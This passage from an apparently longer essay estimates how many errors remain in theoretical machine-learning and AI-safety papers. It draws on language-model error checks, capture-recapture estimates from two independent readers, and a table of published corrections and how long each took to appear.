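Most of the mistakes were minor, but a few were not. A proof in a 2020 ICLR paper on optimal control compares an agent that always takes the same action with an agent that picks an action at random from a continuous range. The proof requires a limit on how many times more likely the first agent is to take an action than the second. No such limit exists, because the random agent has zero probability of picking any particular action. According to the researcher who reviewed the case, this mistake invalidates three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The researcher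 also used a counterexample to show that a theorem about neural networks in another paper was false.

Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker classified 76 as substantive and the researchers classified 86 as substantive, but only 62 were in both groups. Because the two classifications often differed, the share of papers with a substantive error is much less certain than the number of mistakes.

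The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Part of the rise is due to longer files, because NeurIPS began requiring authors to include appendices in the main file during this period. But the average also rose when Bianchi and colleagues looked only at the first ten pages.

These results apply only partly to safety theory. Some safety theory appears at the same conferences, but most papers there are mainly experimental, and the error total includes wrong table entries. The checker also excluded questions of judgement, so it would miss most modelling errors.

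Theoretical computer science doesn't seem to have a published count of wrong proofs either. The nearest figure concerns drafts that authors sent to a Google tool for feedback before ICML's 2026 deadline. In ICML's survey of people who used the tool, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had identified significant gaps in the theory that took more than an hour to fix (NeurIPS, 2026). Those who got a useful report may have been more likely to answer, and such a gap can be a missing explanation rather than a false step. The tool also caught these gaps before referees saw the papers, so 35.4% is not an error rate for published work.

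### Estimating what two readers missed

If two people check the same paper separately and list the errors they find, the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many errors remain. Statisticians call the method capture-recapture, after a way of estimating animal populations. Polya's *Probabilities in Proofreading* (1976) applied it to misprints, and Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the same estimate to a 1949 paper by Deming and Chandra Sekhar.

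Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first reader finds 6 errors and the second finds 5, including 3 that the first also found. The second reader found 3 of the first reader's 6, which suggests that she catches about half of all errors. If the 5 errors she found are half of the total, the total is 10. In general, the estimate is the two readers' error counts multiplied together, then divided by the number of errors both found, here 6 × 5 / 3. Together they found 8 different errors, so about 2 remain.

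With numbers this small, a difference of one shared error changes the estimate a lot. If the readers had found 2 errors in common instead of 3, the estimated total would be 15, with 6 unfound. If they had found none in common, the formula would divide by zero. That could easily happen with safety theory. In Open Philanthropy's review of Paper 4, one outside reviewer found the gaps in Lemma 7, while the other missed them but noticed an ambiguous definition.

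A more serious problem is that some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose a paper contains 10 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and each of two readers has a 90% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. On average, each reader finds 10 errors, and about 8 of these are on both lists. The formula puts the total at about 12, and the readers have found nearly 12 between them, so the paper looks almost clean. But about 8 errors remain, nearly all of them subtle. Although the readers worked independently, they both found mostly obvious errors, and the resulting overlap makes them look more thorough than they are.

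*Hazards of optimal proofreading* calculates how far a similar assumption can mislead people deciding when to stop proofreading. In one case it describes as plausible, the expected number of remaining errors was 22 times the estimate.

Every reader may miss some of the same errors. If the whole field assumes that the human at the off switch never errs, no reader will list that assumption as an error, and the overlap between readers' lists can't reveal it. Litvak's test measured a blind spot of this kind directly because it used planted errors, so he knew about the seven that every AI system missed, but nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper.

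*An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a similar experience with a real proof. Several independent AI reviews had missed gaps in two cases of the argument. The author then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to formalise the paper in Lean, and this exposed the gaps on the second day.

The bias can also go the other way. If a mathematician checks only the proofs and a safety researcher checks only the assumptions, their lists of errors will hardly overlap even if both are thorough, and the formula will overestimate how many errors remain.

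Capture-recapture needs separate lists of specific errors, but conferences mostly record scores and decisions. The Alignment Journal's plan to withhold the AI report until referees have submitted their own would produce such lists. Its editors could then make a rough estimate of the number of errors in each paper, which they should usually treat as a minimum.

### What silence is worth

Most theoretical papers have no known errors, but how strongly this suggests they are correct depends on who has checked them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 theorems, 200 are wrong. Two people read every proof carefully, and each independently catches half of the errors. The first reader misses 100 of the wrong theorems, and the second misses 50 of those. Neither objects to any of the 800 correct theorems, so 850 theorems remain, of which 50, or about 6%, are wrong. If nobody had read the proofs, there would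 also be no known errors, but 20% of the theorems would be wrong.

These numbers are also invented, but they let readers compare situations that look the same from outside because, in every row of the table, no one has reported an error.

| What happened before the silence | Chance that the theorem is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody read the proof | 20% |
| One careful reading | 11% |
| Two careful, independent readings | 6% |
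| Two careful readings by people who miss exactly the same errors | 11% |
| A 50% chance of two careful, independent readings, and otherwise none | 14% |
| Two careful, independent readings, but readers report only half of what they find | 12% |

Someone who finds a preprint without comments is usually in the fifth situation, often with less than a 50% chance that anyone has read the proof. If that chance is 10%, the lack of comments reduces the probability of error only from 20% to about 19%. A note from one reviewer saying which proofs they checked can therefore be better evidence than years without complaints.

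The estimate also depends on the initial chance of error. If that is Lamport's one in three instead of 20%, two readings that find no error leave an 11% chance of one. Such readings may do little to rule out modelling errors. If each reader has only a 5% chance of noticing a bad assumption, because both have seen it in many earlier papers, two readings that find nothing reduce a 20% chance of error to 18%.

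### Further corrections and how long they took

The table below lists some corrections, with their dates, in addition to those in safety theory described earlier. They come from a limited search of papers that report errors. Nobody has systematically searched errata, arXiv version notes or edited forum posts for more.

Only the first is from safety theory. Researchers who study AI agents' incentives draw diagrams of which variables influence which, and use a rule to tell from the diagram whether an agent could benefit from observing something. The rule is complete if, whenever it says an observation could matter, the best policy depends on that observation for some set of probabilities. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives a proof of completeness for agents that take a single action. *Agent Incentives* (2021) offers "a new, corrected, proof"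 for the value of information, and describes it as the first correct proof of completeness to its authors' knowledge. The quoted wording doesn't make clear which earlier proof was faulty, so the table gives no lag for this case.

The three economics cases come from *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026). Its author helped correct all three, then used them to test language models.

| Original | Problem | Who corrected or identified it | Where | Lag |
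|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness proof for the value of information | Proof error | Authors of a later paper | The later paper, 2021 | Unconfirmed |
| Economics paper, 1992 | Wrong proof of a true result | Its author and a colleague | Later work, 2023 | 31 years |
| Economics paper, 2018 | Inconsistent definition of "bubble" | Two other researchers | Later work, 2025 | 7 years |
| Economics paper, 2019 | Wrong proof, repaired with stronger assumptions | Its authors | Later work, 2020 | 1 year |
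| *Annals* theorem on polynomials, 2020 | False in a trivial case | Language models auditing a translation | Appendix to a later paper, 2026 | 6 years |
| *Annals* theorem on thresholds, 2021 | Missing assumption | Language models auditing a translation | Appendix to a later paper, 2026 | 5 years |
| ICLR paper on optimal control, 2020 | Invalid step behind three main results | Language model, confirmed by a researcher | Later study, 2025 | 5 years |
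| ICLR paper on graph neural networks, 2021 | False theorem | Language model, confirmed by a researcher | Later study, 2025 | 4 years |
| Lamport's talks, from about 2009 | Overclaim | Lamport | His website, 2019 | Up to 10 years |

The lags are differences between calendar years, and someone may have noticed an error privately long before it was reported. They also do not show how long a typical error lasts, because they exclude errors that will be found later or never. An error in a 2024 paper that takes 31 years to surface will not appear in any table until 2055, so recent papers can contribute only short lags.

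It is unconfirmed whether any of the published originals now carries a notice. Readers of the two ICLR papers cannot learn of the errors from the study that found them, because Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased the passages and did not name the papers.
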